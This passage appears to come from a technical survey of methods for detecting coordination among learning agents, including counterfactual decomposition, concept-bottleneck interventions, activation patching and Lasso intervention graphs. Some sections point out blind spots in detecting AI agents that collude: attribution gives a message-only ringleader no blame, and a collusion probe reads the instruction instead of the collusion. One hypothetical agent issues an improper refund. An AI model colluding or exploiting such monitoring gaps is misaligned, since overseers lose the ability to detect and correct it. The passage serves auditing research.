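Agents that do well with partners they didn't train with may still share a convention. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving agents from five random seeds and found that agents from different seeds drove together about as well as agents from the same seed. The paper concludes that the agents don't rely on conventions specific to a seed. But all of them were trained by the same method, so they could have learned the same convention, such as who gives way at a junction.

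### Changing the surroundings

A team can look coordinated while each member plays back a memorised sequence of actions. *SMACv2* (2022) showed this in a widely used set of battles in the video game StarCraft II. The researchers trained agents that knew only their own identity and the time step, and could not see allies or enemies. On several maps these agents won as often as agents with the usual view, and on all but four maps at least one such team learned to play well. The battles always started from the same positions with the same units, so a fixed sequence was often enough to win. SMACv2 therefore randomises the starting positions and the units. The experiment shows that agents can win these battles without seeing other units, but agents that can see them may still use that information.

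In Cleanup, the investigator can swap the starting positions of agents A and B. If A cleans only because it starts nearest the river, B will clean after the swap. If A instead crosses the whole map to clean, the role is tied to A rather than to the starting position. Neither result rules out a convention, since "whoever starts nearest cleans" could itself be a convention.

Duplicating a resource helps when agents may be meeting only because they both need it. Suppose A and B take turns at the only gap that leads to the river, and the investigator opens a second gap beside it. If they still take turns when neither has to wait, congestion can't be the reason. If they stop, the result is ambiguous, because agents that had been giving way to each other would also stop.

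Changing the surroundings by degrees can help. In their flocking task, Luo and Li varied how strongly one robot shelters the other, from no shelter to one and a half times the normal amount, without changing the reward. When partners learned alongside them, robots that used a machine-discovered learning rule averaged about 0.3 over training at every setting. When partners learned in a separate world, the average fell from −0.17 without shelter to −0.49 with the most shelter. The growing gap suggests that the partner's adaptation matters more as the robots affect each other more. But the gap was already nearly 0.5 without shelter, so something besides shelter makes it useful to have partners that learn alongside the robots.

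### Splitting the effect of one action

All these experiments measure total effects. Someone judging coordination also wants to know how much of an effect passed through what other agents did next. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) defines the part that passes through a chosen set of agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses that definition to divide up the total effect.

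They write a Markov game as equations in which each state and each action has its own independent noise term, representing chance. Anyone who knew the values of all the noise terms could recompute a run exactly, or with one action changed.

Let τ be the recorded run, Y its outcome (here the group's harvest) and a the action that an agent might have taken instead at some step. Y_a is the harvest that would have followed from a. The *total counterfactual effect* is

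TCFE = E[Y_a | τ] − Y(τ),

where E averages over all values of the noise that could have produced τ.

To split this, they imagine a mixed run. The agent takes its original action, but afterwards every agent does what it would have done if the action had been a. With Y_I for the harvest in that run, the *total agent-specific effect* is

ASE = E[Y_I | τ] − Y(τ),

and the *reverse state-specific effect* is

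RSSE = E[Y_I | τ] − E[Y_a | τ].

Subtracting RSSE from ASE removes the mixed run and leaves TCFE = ASE − RSSE. So ASE is the part of TCFE that passes through agents' later actions, and −RSSE is the part that passes through changes of state, such as cleaner water.

Suppose A stayed in the orchard in the recorded run, and we ask what would have happened if it had cleaned. B was about to leave for the river, and C was picking apples on the near side of the orchard. If A cleans, B stays to pick apples and C moves to the far side. For simplicity, we keep A's later actions the same in every run.

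| A's action | What B and C do afterwards | Apples |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the orchard | As recorded | 20 |
| Cleans | Respond freely | 26 |
| Cleans | As recorded | 22 |
| Stays in the orchard | As if A had cleaned | 23 |

Cleaning adds six apples in total, and two of them remain when B and C act as they did in the recording. In the mixed run in the last row, B and C's responses add three apples without any cleaning. ASE is therefore 3, rather than the 4 left by subtracting two from six, and −RSSE is 26 − 23 = 3.

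The discrepancy is one apple that grew because A cleaned and was picked because B stayed. The formula counts it with the states, but holding the later actions fixed first would count it with the agents. Although the method is consistent, "the agents' part" is three or four apples depending on the definition, so a careful investigator would report both figures.

### Sharing the agents' part

To divide the three apples between B and C, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group produces. ASE(S) is the effect when only the agents in the set S change their later actions and the rest act as recorded. With n agents, agent j's share is

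φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [ASE(S with j) − ASE(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't include j. In other words, the agents join one at a time, each gets credit for what it adds, and the rule averages over every order in which they could join.

Suppose B's staying adds one apple while C is still picking on the near side, and C's moving adds none while B is away at the river. Together they add three. If B joins first, it is credited with 1 apple and C with 2. If C joins first, it gets 0 and B gets 3. The averages are 2 for B and 1 for C, which add up to ASE. A gets nothing here because its later actions don't change, but in general the acting agent receives a share too. The number of runs needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

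These shares don't measure coordination. B's two apples count as passing through B even if B looked only at the water. The greedy pursuers that ignored one another would also get shares, since each changes course when the evader does.

### What chance would have done

The calculation depends on how random events would have turned out in runs that never happened, which the data don't show. In the earlier example, where B copies A with probability 0.82, the chance that B would have stayed with A could therefore be anything from 78% to 100%.

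Triantafyllou and colleagues narrow such ranges to a single value by assuming *noise monotonicity*. Under this assumption, each variable's possible values can be ordered so that, whatever the circumstances, a higher noise term never produces a lower value. For B, suppose going ranks above staying and the noise u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. B then goes if u is above 0.18 when A goes, and if u is above 0.82 when A stays. Since A and B both went, u was above 0.18. The chance that it was also above 0.82 is 0.18/0.82, or 22%, so if A had stayed, B would have stayed too with probability 78%.

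No amount of recorded play can test this assumption, because a model that satisfies it can reproduce the observed behaviour of any game of this kind. The assumption restricts only what the model implies about runs that never happened. With three or more actions, the answer can also depend on how the actions are ordered, and "clean", "turn left" and "step forward" have no natural order. An investigator who controls the simulator can avoid guessing by saving the random numbers and the code that turned them into actions.

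Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much the assumed order of actions matters by having six agents move through a network of nodes, trying to end up two to a node. In 500 failed runs, they found 854 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 75 percentage points. Small errors in the agents' estimated policies had little effect on the accuracy of the agent-specific effects, but assuming the wrong order of actions could cause large errors. Reversing the right order caused much smaller errors, as expected, because the same outcomes remain linked.

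### A planner without credit

The 2024 paper tests the full decomposition in a grid where two actors collect and deliver objects on instructions from a language model, the Planner. In the recorded run, both actors picked up pink objects and the total reward was 183.2. The researchers forced one actor to disobey and take a green object. The Planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point, and in one sampled version of the new run the reward rose to 199.0.

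Triantafyllou and colleagues attributed all of the agents' part to the disobedient actor. The other actor scored zero because it didn't respond. The Planner did respond, but it also scored zero because its instructions can't change the grid directly and the method already holds the actor's moves fixed. In a search for collusion, the method would therefore give a score of zero to a ringleader who only sends messages.

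Their other test uses a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI suggests one of eight treatments in each round, and a clinician can override it. In one failed treatment, a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have succeeded with probability 0.82. About 0.37 of that 0.82 passes through the later actions of the AI and the clinician, and about 0.45 through the patient's condition. The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't foresee the AI's reactions should bear 73.5% of the blame.

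If the method works, the clinician's share of the effect of changing the AI's choices should shrink as the clinician's trust in the AI grows, and reach zero when the clinician never overrides it. Both happened across 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. Adding the separate effects for the clinician and the AI missed the total by up to 95%, so the Shapley calculation is necessary. The true order of the noise is unknown, but five other randomly chosen orders led to similar conclusions.

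### When forcing an action hides the difference

Forcing an action can also destroy the information an investigator needs. Suppose the river's current is slow half the time and fast the other half, but nobody recorded it. The cleaning beam removes four pieces of waste when the current is slow and none when it is fast. One agent senses the current and cleans only when it is slow, so it removes four pieces per attempt. Another has learned to clean only when the current is fast, so it removes none. If the investigator forces either agent to clean at random moments, the beam removes two pieces per attempt on average, so the two agents look alike.

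Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, construct two versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects choose between silence and betrayal. Hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect both the suspects' inclinations and their payoffs. The suspects read these circumstances correctly in one version and always misread them in the other. Forcing any given combination of choices produces the same average payoffs in both versions. For example, constant betrayal earns each suspect −1.9. But when the suspects follow their inclinations, they average 0 in the first version and −2.4 in the second.

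The suspects in the second version stay silent more often, 60% of the time compared with 40%. An observer who took silence as a sign of cooperation would pick the wrong pair as the successful one.

Maiti and Bareinboim prove that any Markov game in which some agent has at least two actions has a pair of versions like this, and that the gap in payoffs can be arbitrarily large. They propose that agents treat their own inclinations as information. For example, suspects who always misread their circumstances would earn 0 by doing the opposite of what they feel inclined to do.

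An investigator can use the same idea with software agents, since it is easy to let the policy choose an action, record the choice and then carry out a different one. In the river example, forced cleaning would remove four pieces of waste when the first agent had chosen to clean and none when it had not, which would expose the hidden current. Some runs without interference are also useful, because ordinary play would have distinguished the two versions of the dilemma.

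Maiti and Bareinboim assume that the hidden influences on different agents are independent, and so do Triantafyllou and colleagues. Neither framework therefore covers a confounder that two agents share, such as an unrecorded signal they both follow, which is the case most likely to be mistaken for coordination.

### Rerunning language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have adapted these methods to language-model agents, mostly to find out which step caused a failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, treats agent-specific effects as part of the theoretical basis for this work. Removing an agent disrupts even more here than in Cleanup, because later agents build on the text that earlier ones produce. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that keeping or removing agents therefore doesn't fully define what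 is being measured. C3, a method described in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), makes a smaller change. It keeps the conversation up to one decision fixed, samples other messages the agent might have sent there, and compares what follows.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that reruns a single agent from any chosen step. The difficulties Shah describes also apply to teams of agents. Commercial services can return different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so the tool reports how often a rerun chose the same action as the original. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed did replay exactly.

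Redrawing one step also redraws all the steps after it. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to grant an improper refund and then issues it. Redrawing the harmless lookup seems to prevent the refund, but only because the agent then decides again. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome. If A's message persuades B to do harm, that step is B's decision if B might still have refused, and A's message if B was certain to comply.

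The rule identifies a single step, so it can't describe a failure that needs two. For those failures, Shah also uses the Shapley value, calculated across steps. In a simulated failure that required two steps to go wrong, those two steps received 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame, and an irrelevant step received almost none. All of Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, because repeated runs with real ones could issue the same refund a hundred times.

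## Changing what an agent believes about the others

An investigator with access to an agent's network can change only the agent's internal estimate of its partner, such as where the partner is standing. The game, the partner and what the agent sees, which the earlier experiments changed, all stay the same. If the agent then does worse, it was relying on that estimate.

In most networks, nobody knows whether the network has an estimate of the other agents, or where it is. Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, avoided this problem by training agents whose estimates are labeled. Grupen's 2023 dissertation describes the experiments in more detail.

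### Agents that act on labelled estimates

The design, called a concept bottleneck policy, splits an agent's network in two. The first part, f, turns the agent's observation o into estimates of a list of named quantities, or concepts:

ĉ = f(o).

In a cooking game, the concepts include each agent's position, the direction it faces and whether it is carrying a tomato, a dish or soup, as well as the state of the cooking pot. The second part chooses an action a from these estimates alone:

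a ~ π_act(a | ĉ).

The second part never receives the observation, so information about the agent's partner can reach it only through the estimates.

Reinforcement learning alone would give the network no reason to make the estimate labelled "teammate's position" match the teammate's real position. But the simulator knows the true value cⱼ of every concept, so training can add a penalty for wrong estimates:

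L = L_RL + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(cⱼ, ĉⱼ).

Here L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and Lⱼ is the error in the agent's estimate of concept j, for example the squared error if the concept is a number. The weight λ sets how much these errors count. Accurate estimates earn the agent no reward, so it has no incentive to seek out situations that are easy to describe.

A concept intervention replaces an estimate ĉⱼ with another value c̄ⱼ throughout a run. Its effect is the loss of expected total reward,

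E[Σₜ r(sₜ, π_act(ĉⱼ))] − E[Σₜ r(sₜ, π_act(c̄ⱼ))],

where sₜ is the state of the game at step t. To test for coordination, Grupen overwrites everything that each agent estimates about its teammate. Agents that coordinate must use information about each other, Grupen argues, so their reward should fall. Their estimates of everything else are undisturbed at the moment of the change.

### The cooking experiments

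Grupen trained ten policies with λ = 0.1 in Collaborative Cooking, Melting Pot's version of Overcooked, and tested each in 100 runs with five random seeds each. Each side of the kitchen had tomatoes, bowls and a pot, so two cooks could share the work or make soup alone.

Both strategies emerged. In one pair, one cook carried tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. When Grupen overwrote each cook's estimates of the other, the pair's reward fell sharply. In another pair, each cook worked on its own side of the kitchen, and the same intervention did not lower their reward.

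Grupen then averaged the effect over all the policies trained in each of four kitchens.

| Kitchen | Need for coordination | Effect of overwriting estimates of the teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment on both sides | None | The smallest average fall in reward |
| "Passable" and "asymmetric" layouts | Passing items over the counter is fastest, but cooks can manage without | A clear fall, but not to zero |
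| A divider that cooks cannot cross | Each cook can reach only some of the ingredients, so they must pass items | Reward near zero for every policy |

These kitchen-level averages don't show how much reward any particular pair lost. If average reward falls by half, half of the pairs may have lost all their reward while the rest were unaffected, or every pair may have lost half.

A fall in performance also shows only that an agent depended on its estimate of another agent, which can happen without cooperation. A cook that tracks its teammate only to avoid bumping into it would also do worse if that estimate were overwritten. Grupen found dependence on an opponent in Capture the Flag, a Melting Pot game between two teams of two. Shortly after the red team began to win, overwriting one red agent's estimates hurt the team only if they concerned the agent itself, its home flag or the blue team's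 attacker. The other red agent needed its estimates of both flags and of all the other players. Grupen concluded that the first agent was defending and the second attacking, and recordings of the game supported this. The defender's behaviour therefore depended on the blue attacker, even though they were opponents.

### A single cue

Grupen overwrote the coordinating cooks' estimates of each other one at a time to find out which information they were using. Reward dropped only when the overwritten estimate was of which way their teammate was facing, though Grupen had expected the cooks to use several kinds of information.

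The drop might have been caused by the particular replacement value used. One cook mostly faced south, towards the tomatoes, or east, towards the pot, so its teammate's network had little experience of acting on "north" or "west". Grupen therefore took the network's average output for the most common direction and rearranged it to indicate each of the four directions in turn. Reward fell in every case, so unfamiliar directions can't be the whole explanation.

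Even familiar values can form an unfamiliar combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a geometric argument. Suppose two numbers describe a network's internal state, and its normal states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the disc. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and therefore outside the network's normal states. In the kitchen, the cook might receive two incompatible estimates, one that its teammate is facing the tomatoes and another that the teammate is delivering soup at the opposite counter.

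Changing an agent's estimate of a teammate can put its network in a state it wouldn't normally reach. This does no harm if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can also trigger behaviour that never occurs in normal play. Copying all the estimates of the teammate from one moment in another run would keep them consistent with one another, though they might still conflict with the rest of the scene. Another remedy is to prepare the network for such changes during training. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) does this by sometimes replacing an estimated concept with its true value. Its concepts describe the team's cooperation as a whole, though, so changing one doesn't test what one agent believes about another.

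Grupen also trained new cooks after removing orientation from the list of concepts. Their coordination depended mainly on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Evidently, several cues can support teamwork in this kitchen. Grupen suggests that relying on a single cue helps explain why trained agents often fail with unfamiliar partners.

### Agents that do nothing useful

A claim of teamwork usually implies that both agents contribute. To test this, Grupen overwrites an agent's estimates of itself, including its position and orientation. This should make the agent useless, so the team's reward should fall only if the agent had been contributing.

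Grupen tried this on three pairs of cooks. Reward fell sharply when both cooks were productive, and not at all for a cook that never moved. It fell slightly in the third pair, where only one cook was productive but the two shared a workspace. Grupen interprets the size of the fall as a measure of how lazy an agent is.

That interpretation is doubtful in the third case. A cook that no longer knows where it is may wander into its partner's way, so the team can lose reward even if the cook never contributed anything. Removing the cook would settle this, because the team would lose reward if the cook had been helping and might gain if it had been in the way. The test may also miss an agent that helps by staying put, for example by leaving a narrow passage free.

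### Leaks and other weaknesses of the bottleneck

The labels on the estimates are unreliable if an estimate contains information its label doesn't describe. Suppose the pot is half full, and a cook's network estimates this as 0.50 when the teammate is far away and 0.52 when it is near. Training barely penalizes this error, but the second part of the network can learn to infer from it whether the teammate is near. Overwriting the estimates labelled "teammate" would then leave the cook with information about its teammate, and the test could miss real coordination. If an estimate of the teammate instead contained hidden information about the pot, the test could make a cook that works alone look coordinated.

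Grupen checked for leaks by replacing every estimate with the true value, which removes any information hidden in the estimates. Average reward fell only slightly, and Grupen concluded that the estimates were mostly faithful. But Grupen ran this check on agents trained in Cleanup, not on the cooks. The true values also included things outside the five-by-five window that each agent could see, which may have raised reward and so hidden part of the loss from removing a leak.

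As a second check, Grupen trained cooks in the kitchen with duplicate equipment so that the reward loss could not alter the part of the network that makes the estimates. Training for reward therefore couldn't add extra information to the estimates to help with the task. These cooks scored about as well as the others, so cooks didn't need that extra information to play well.

The choice of λ also matters. Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values between 0.01 and 10. With λ up to 0.5, the agents did as well as ordinary agents trained without a concept loss. Above 0.75 they did worse. At 5 or more, their reward fell to zero everywhere except in the kitchen with duplicate equipment, because training favored accurate estimates and neglected the task. An investigator who set λ too high might therefore find no coordination only because the agents had never learned the task.

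Someone also has to write the list of concepts, a limitation Grupen acknowledges. Matching the reward of ordinary agents shows that the list was sufficient to play well, but not that ordinary agents use the same cues. This is a serious problem when investigating an existing system, because the same training method in the same kitchen produced both pairs that coordinated and pairs that didn't. Retraining two suspect agents with a bottleneck could easily produce a pair that behaves differently from the original.

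Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, let the network learn its own concepts and then work out what each one refers to. They also use the network's learned weights to calculate how much each agent depends on each teammate. In a StarCraft battle, one agent's dependence on its two teammates was split 0.502 to 0.498 at the start, and the share for a teammate chasing an enemy later rose to 0.541. But the shares always add up to one, so even an agent that ignored both teammates would appear to depend on them. A better test would be to overwrite the teammate's concepts and watch what the agent does.

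### When overwriting changes nothing

Grupen infers from an unchanged reward that the agents were not "explicitly coordinating", meaning that they were not directly using signals from each other. They may still have been coordinating in another way. In Grupen's pursuit game, pursuers that couldn't see one another coordinated by each approaching from a fixed side. The intervention would have had no effect on these pursuers because they had no estimates of one another to overwrite.

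The cooks that worked on opposite sides of the kitchen may be a similar case. If they learned a convention during joint training about which side each would take, the intervention would not reveal it, but pairing cooks from separate training runs might.

Redundant cues are another reason why nothing may happen. Suppose a cook fetches a dish when its teammate turns away from the pot or when the pot is full, and in practice both happen at the same moment. Let u and v be 1 if the cook's estimates include the first and second cue, and 0 if not. If R is the reward when the cook fetches the dish on time, the team earns

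R × [1 − (1 − u)(1 − v)].

Normally both cues are present and the team earns R. Removing either one leaves the reward at R, because the other still works. Removing both reduces the reward to zero. An investigator who overwrote only one estimate at a time would wrongly conclude that the cook used neither cue.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much such experiments can miss when they change one cue at a time. Suppose the investigator knows only that reward is a cubic polynomial in the cues. With two cues, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and the experiments supply at most 7 independent constraints on them. With five cues, it has 56 coefficients, and they supply at most 16.

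These figures are for an idealised case. In 185 runs with three language models, changing one component at a time never missed an interaction completely, but in 171 of those runs the mean-square signal from the predicted interaction was more than ten times as large when both components changed together. Interactions can also be small. In one well-studied mechanism in the language model GPT-2 small, changing one component altered another's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

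Grupen's main test overwrites all the estimates of the teammate together, so it catches redundancy among them. It would still miss the coordination in the cook example, because the state of the pot is not a fact about the teammate. The teammate filled the pot, so the cooks are coordinating through it, much as agents in Cleanup can coordinate through the water. Overwriting the estimate of the pot as well wouldn't help, since even a cook working alone needs to know when the soup is ready. The experimenter would have to change the game, for example by filling the pot at times unrelated to what the teammate does.

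Reward is also a coarse measure, because the total may stay the same if one cook makes a mistake and the other makes up for it. Recording each agent's actions as well as the reward would reveal these changes.

### Networks without labels

Most agents have no bottleneck. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) argues that researchers should study these agents' networks as they are, because designs with built-in explanations are hard to scale to many agents and can reduce performance. It recommends activation patching, among other methods. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as overwriting some of a network's activations, the numbers its units compute, with activations saved from a run on a different input.

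In the kitchen, an investigator could save a cook's activations from a scene in which its teammate faces the pot, then insert some of them when the cook sees the same scene with the teammate facing away. If the cook now acts as if its teammate faced the pot, those activations probably carry the information about the teammate's orientation. Replacing an entire layer of a simple network without memory would have the same effect as showing the cook the first scene, so it would test whether the cook responds to its teammate's orientation but wouldn't show where that information is.

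Replacing only part of a layer can produce an effect that has nothing to do with how the network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The method at issue changes the activations along a single direction v of length 1. If x is the current activation and x′ the saved one, the patched activation is

x + (v·x′ − v·x)v.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 when the teammate faces the pot and −1 when it faces away, but it has no effect on the rest of the network. The second is always 0 in normal play, but the cook would fetch a dish if it rose to 1. Patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1), so the cook fetches a dish. The diagonal then seems to carry the cook's belief about its teammate, although the cook has never used that information. Replacing both units would give (1, 0)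 and leave the cook's behavior unchanged, which would show that the first result was misleading.

Another safeguard is to check whether any disturbance of the same kind would have had the same effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) does this by repeating its patching procedure with random activations.

Recent evidence suggests that networks can hold separate beliefs about separate agents without labels to encourage it. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the joint behaviour of two simple simulated agents that reacted to each other. Each agent had a hidden internal state, and the network came to represent the probabilities of each agent's possible states in a separate part of its activations. When the researchers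 replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what they should have been under the new belief. This kind of editing did not work well for some other pairs of simulated agents.

The network in this experiment was an observer, not one of the agents, so the result doesn't show that agents model their partners in this way. Finding two separate beliefs in an observer also wouldn't prove that the agents influence each other. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that two agents reacting to each other could have produced any joint sequence of two signals, including the actions of two agents that only follow a shared light.

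### Editing beliefs in language models

Investigators often begin with a probe, a small classifier used to detect a belief or intention from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not what it represents or whether the model uses it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that a published collusion probe could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that received the same instruction and refused, because it had mostly learned to detect the instruction.

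Changing the activations is a stronger test, though the results so far are mixed. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles true and false beliefs. The researchers shifted the model's activations along a direction that separates the two cases. They then restored the original signals in 26 attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, to see how much of the effect depended on them. They repeated this with three random sets of 26 heads from the same layers for comparison. The selected heads accounted for part of the effect.

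The paper attributes the model's success to a general mechanism for detecting divergence. An edit meant to change what a model thinks another agent believes might therefore also change how it handles other kinds of divergence, so a change in its behaviour would be hard to interpret.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows why a failed edit is also weak evidence. A probe could predict fairly well from a model's activations how decisive its choice of action would be. But replacing a small part of those activations with the corresponding part from another run never produced the intended action. At the best layer tested, replacing all the activations for up to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of the model's reasoning produced it in 20.8% of cases. According to the paper, the model may still use the information, since the failure shows only that these edits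 didn't control the action.

Editing the model's written reasoning had much stronger effects in the same study. An investigator could likewise edit the sentence where one language-model agent in a team notes what another is doing, then let the first agent continue from there. This doesn't require access to the model's activations, but the agent may notice that the edited note contradicts the messages it has received.

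## Learning a graph from many interventions

Overwriting estimates one at a time soon produces too many results to read individually. In Cleanup, each agent that Grupen trained estimated every agent's position and orientation, as well as the positions of the nearest pollution and the nearest apple. With four agents, that would make ten estimates each and 40 possible interventions, any of which could change the rewards of all four. Grupen therefore summarised the results in an intervention graph, where each node is an intervention and edges join interventions with related outcomes.

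### From rewards to edges

For each intervention, Grupen recorded the average reward of every agent, which gives a row of numbers. Lasso regression then predicts each row as a weighted sum of the others. If xᵢ is the row for intervention i, the regression chooses the weights βⱼ that minimise

‖xᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ‖² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where both sums run over all the other interventions. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on the weights, and α sets its strength. A penalty of this form makes many of the weights exactly zero. An edge joins two interventions if either row has a non-zero weight in the prediction of the other.

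This method, called Lasso neighbourhood selection, is normally used on data with many separate observations of each variable, such as the activity of genes in hundreds of patients. Under suitable assumptions, a missing edge then means that two variables give no further information about each other once the rest are known. In Grupen's version the agents take the place of the patients, so a game with four agents gives only four observations, all from the same game.

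### A collision in Cleanup

Grupen first compared the agents' results with and without interventions. Under intervention, the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 were correlated. Both agents also stood idle more often and came closer to each other. One could reasonably have concluded that the two were coordinating their movements and needed accurate estimates of each other to do so.

The graph was evidence against this, because no edge connected Agent 1's estimates of Agent 2 with Agent 2's estimates of Agent 1. Instead, a strong edge joined the intervention that overwrote Agent 1's estimate of where the nearest pollution was with the one that overwrote its estimate of which way Agent 4 was facing. The same edge appeared when Grupen built graphs from idle time and from the distances between agents.

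A recording of the game helped explain the pattern. Agent 4 kept running to the river to clean, and apples then grew in the part of the orchard it had left. Agent 1 used the pollution and Agent 4's orientation to judge when to go there and eat them. When it misjudged either one, its routine broke down and it ran into Agent 2. These collisions affected both agents' rewards, which is why the rewards were correlated.

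So Agent 1 was exploiting Agent 4's habits. This counts as coordination by the definition used so far, although nothing in the account suggests that Agent 4 noticed Agent 1. Agents 1 and 2 merely got in each other's way.

Most of the evidence for this account comes from the interventions and the recording. The edge joins two of Agent 1's own estimates, so it gives no information about why Agent 4 cleans. It was useful because it picked out two interventions from a long list, so Grupen knew what to look for in the recording.

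The account also doesn't rule out one kind of coordination, in which Agents 1 and 2 kept out of each other's way in ordinary play because each had learned a route that suited the other's. Overwriting estimates wouldn't reveal such a convention, but replacing Agent 2 with an equally skilled agent from another training run might.

### Levers and doors

Grupen explains the method with a small game that also helps show when to trust an edge. Two agents enter a room with a red lever and a blue lever, and the colour of the wall indicates which one is correct. Agent 1 pulls first and Agent 2 second, and each earns a reward of 1 for choosing correctly. If both do, Agent 1 goes on to a room with K doors, where a gold star marks the one door that gives another reward of 1. Grupen assumes that an agent chooses at random when someone overwrites the estimate it needs.

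| Overwritten estimate | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Row after subtracting its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | not in the graph |
| Agent 1's lever | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Agent 1's door | 1 + 1/K | 1 | (1/2K, −1/2K) |
| Agent 2's lever | 1.5 | 0.5 | (1/2, −1/2) |

In the last row, for example, Agent 1 earns 1 from its own lever but reaches the doors only half the time, because Agent 2 is guessing.

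With two doors, Grupen reports a strong edge between Agent 1's door and Agent 2's lever, and no edge from Agent 1's lever to either. Grupen interprets the edge as a sign that Agent 1's choice of door relies on Agent 2's choice of lever. The dissertation doesn't show how the rewards lead to the edge, but we can work it out by hand.

Lasso programs usually fit a constant, which amounts to subtracting each row's average first. The reported graph fits that procedure. (Without it, Agent 1's lever would also have an edge at any penalty below 5.) The first row then vanishes, and the other two are proportional. To predict the door row from the row for Agent 2's lever, the regression minimises

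2(1/2K − β/2)² + α|β|,

which gives β = 1/K − α as long as this is positive, and zero otherwise. Predicting in the other direction gives K(1 − αK), which reaches zero at the same point. The edge therefore disappears once the penalty reaches 1/K. If α is 0.1, the graph has an edge with nine doors and none with ten. But Agent 1 depends on Agent 2 just as much in both games, since a random pull by Agent 2 costs it half a point on average however many doors there are.

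An edge can also appear between agents that don't affect each other. With two agents, subtracting each row's average leaves (d, −d), so any two rows are proportional unless one of them is constant. Suppose agents A and B sit in separate locked rooms, each with two levers. A gets a reward of 3 for pulling the right lever in its room, and B gets 1 for pulling the right lever in its own. Making A guess gives the rewards (1.5, 1), and making B guess gives (3, 0.5). The rule from the levers and doors applies here too, so an edge appears if α is smaller than the product of the two gaps in reward, which is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25.

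Using more agents helps, but four are still too few. With four agents, each row has only three independent numbers after we subtract the average, so three suitably different rows can reproduce any of the other 37 exactly, whatever the interventions were. The penalty then largely determines which edges remain.

Interventions that do nothing are also a problem, because they all leave the rewards at their undisturbed level, so their rows are identical and the graph tends to join them. Interventions that reduce every agent's reward to zero get no edges because their rows are constant, even though such a collapse would be strong evidence that the agents needed something from each other. If teammates share a single reward, every row is constant and the reward graph is empty, however closely they cooperate.

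Edges in these graphs therefore indicate that interventions had similar outcomes, not that one agent affected another, and a missing edge is weak evidence of independence. In the lever game, subtracting the undisturbed rewards from each row would be more informative. The differences show that overwriting either of Agent 1's estimates lowers only Agent 1's reward, while overwriting Agent 2's lowers each agent's reward by half a point. Agent 1's loss in the second case is the dependence the edge was supposed to reveal, and it is visible without a regression.

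### Arrows that stand for causes

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that intervening to change the first would change the second, even if all the other variables were held fixed. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer such a graph from data. One of the oldest methods, the PC algorithm, starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It then removes the edge between any two that are independent, either on their own or once some of the other variables are known.

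The two agents that followed a shared signal matched 82% of the time, but their actions are independent given the signal. The algorithm therefore removes the edge between them and keeps the edges that join each agent to the signal. Such data don't determine which way those edges point. The directions can be determined for the two coins and the bell, because the coins are independent until we know whether the bell rang, and only arrows from the coins to the bell fit that pattern. If nobody recorded the signal, the edge between the agents stays, because the algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause, which is in doubt when someone suspects coordination.

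Researchers have rarely tried causal discovery on groups of learning agents. *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Causal Discovery and Inference* (Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli, 2025) used it to help simulated robots learn. The robots had to reach separate goals, circle a target as a flock, or let each other through a narrow corridor. Each robot first moved at random, and the PC algorithm learned a graph from its actions, observations and rewards. The method then used the graph to predict the reward for each possible action and filtered out the least promising ones.

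The researchers added this filter to three standard learning methods and ran each combination ten times. The filter helped independent learners reach their separate goals but made them worse at flocking and at passing in the corridor. It helped VDN and QMIX, which are cooperative methods, with flocking and passing but not with reaching separate goals. The versions without the filter already scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

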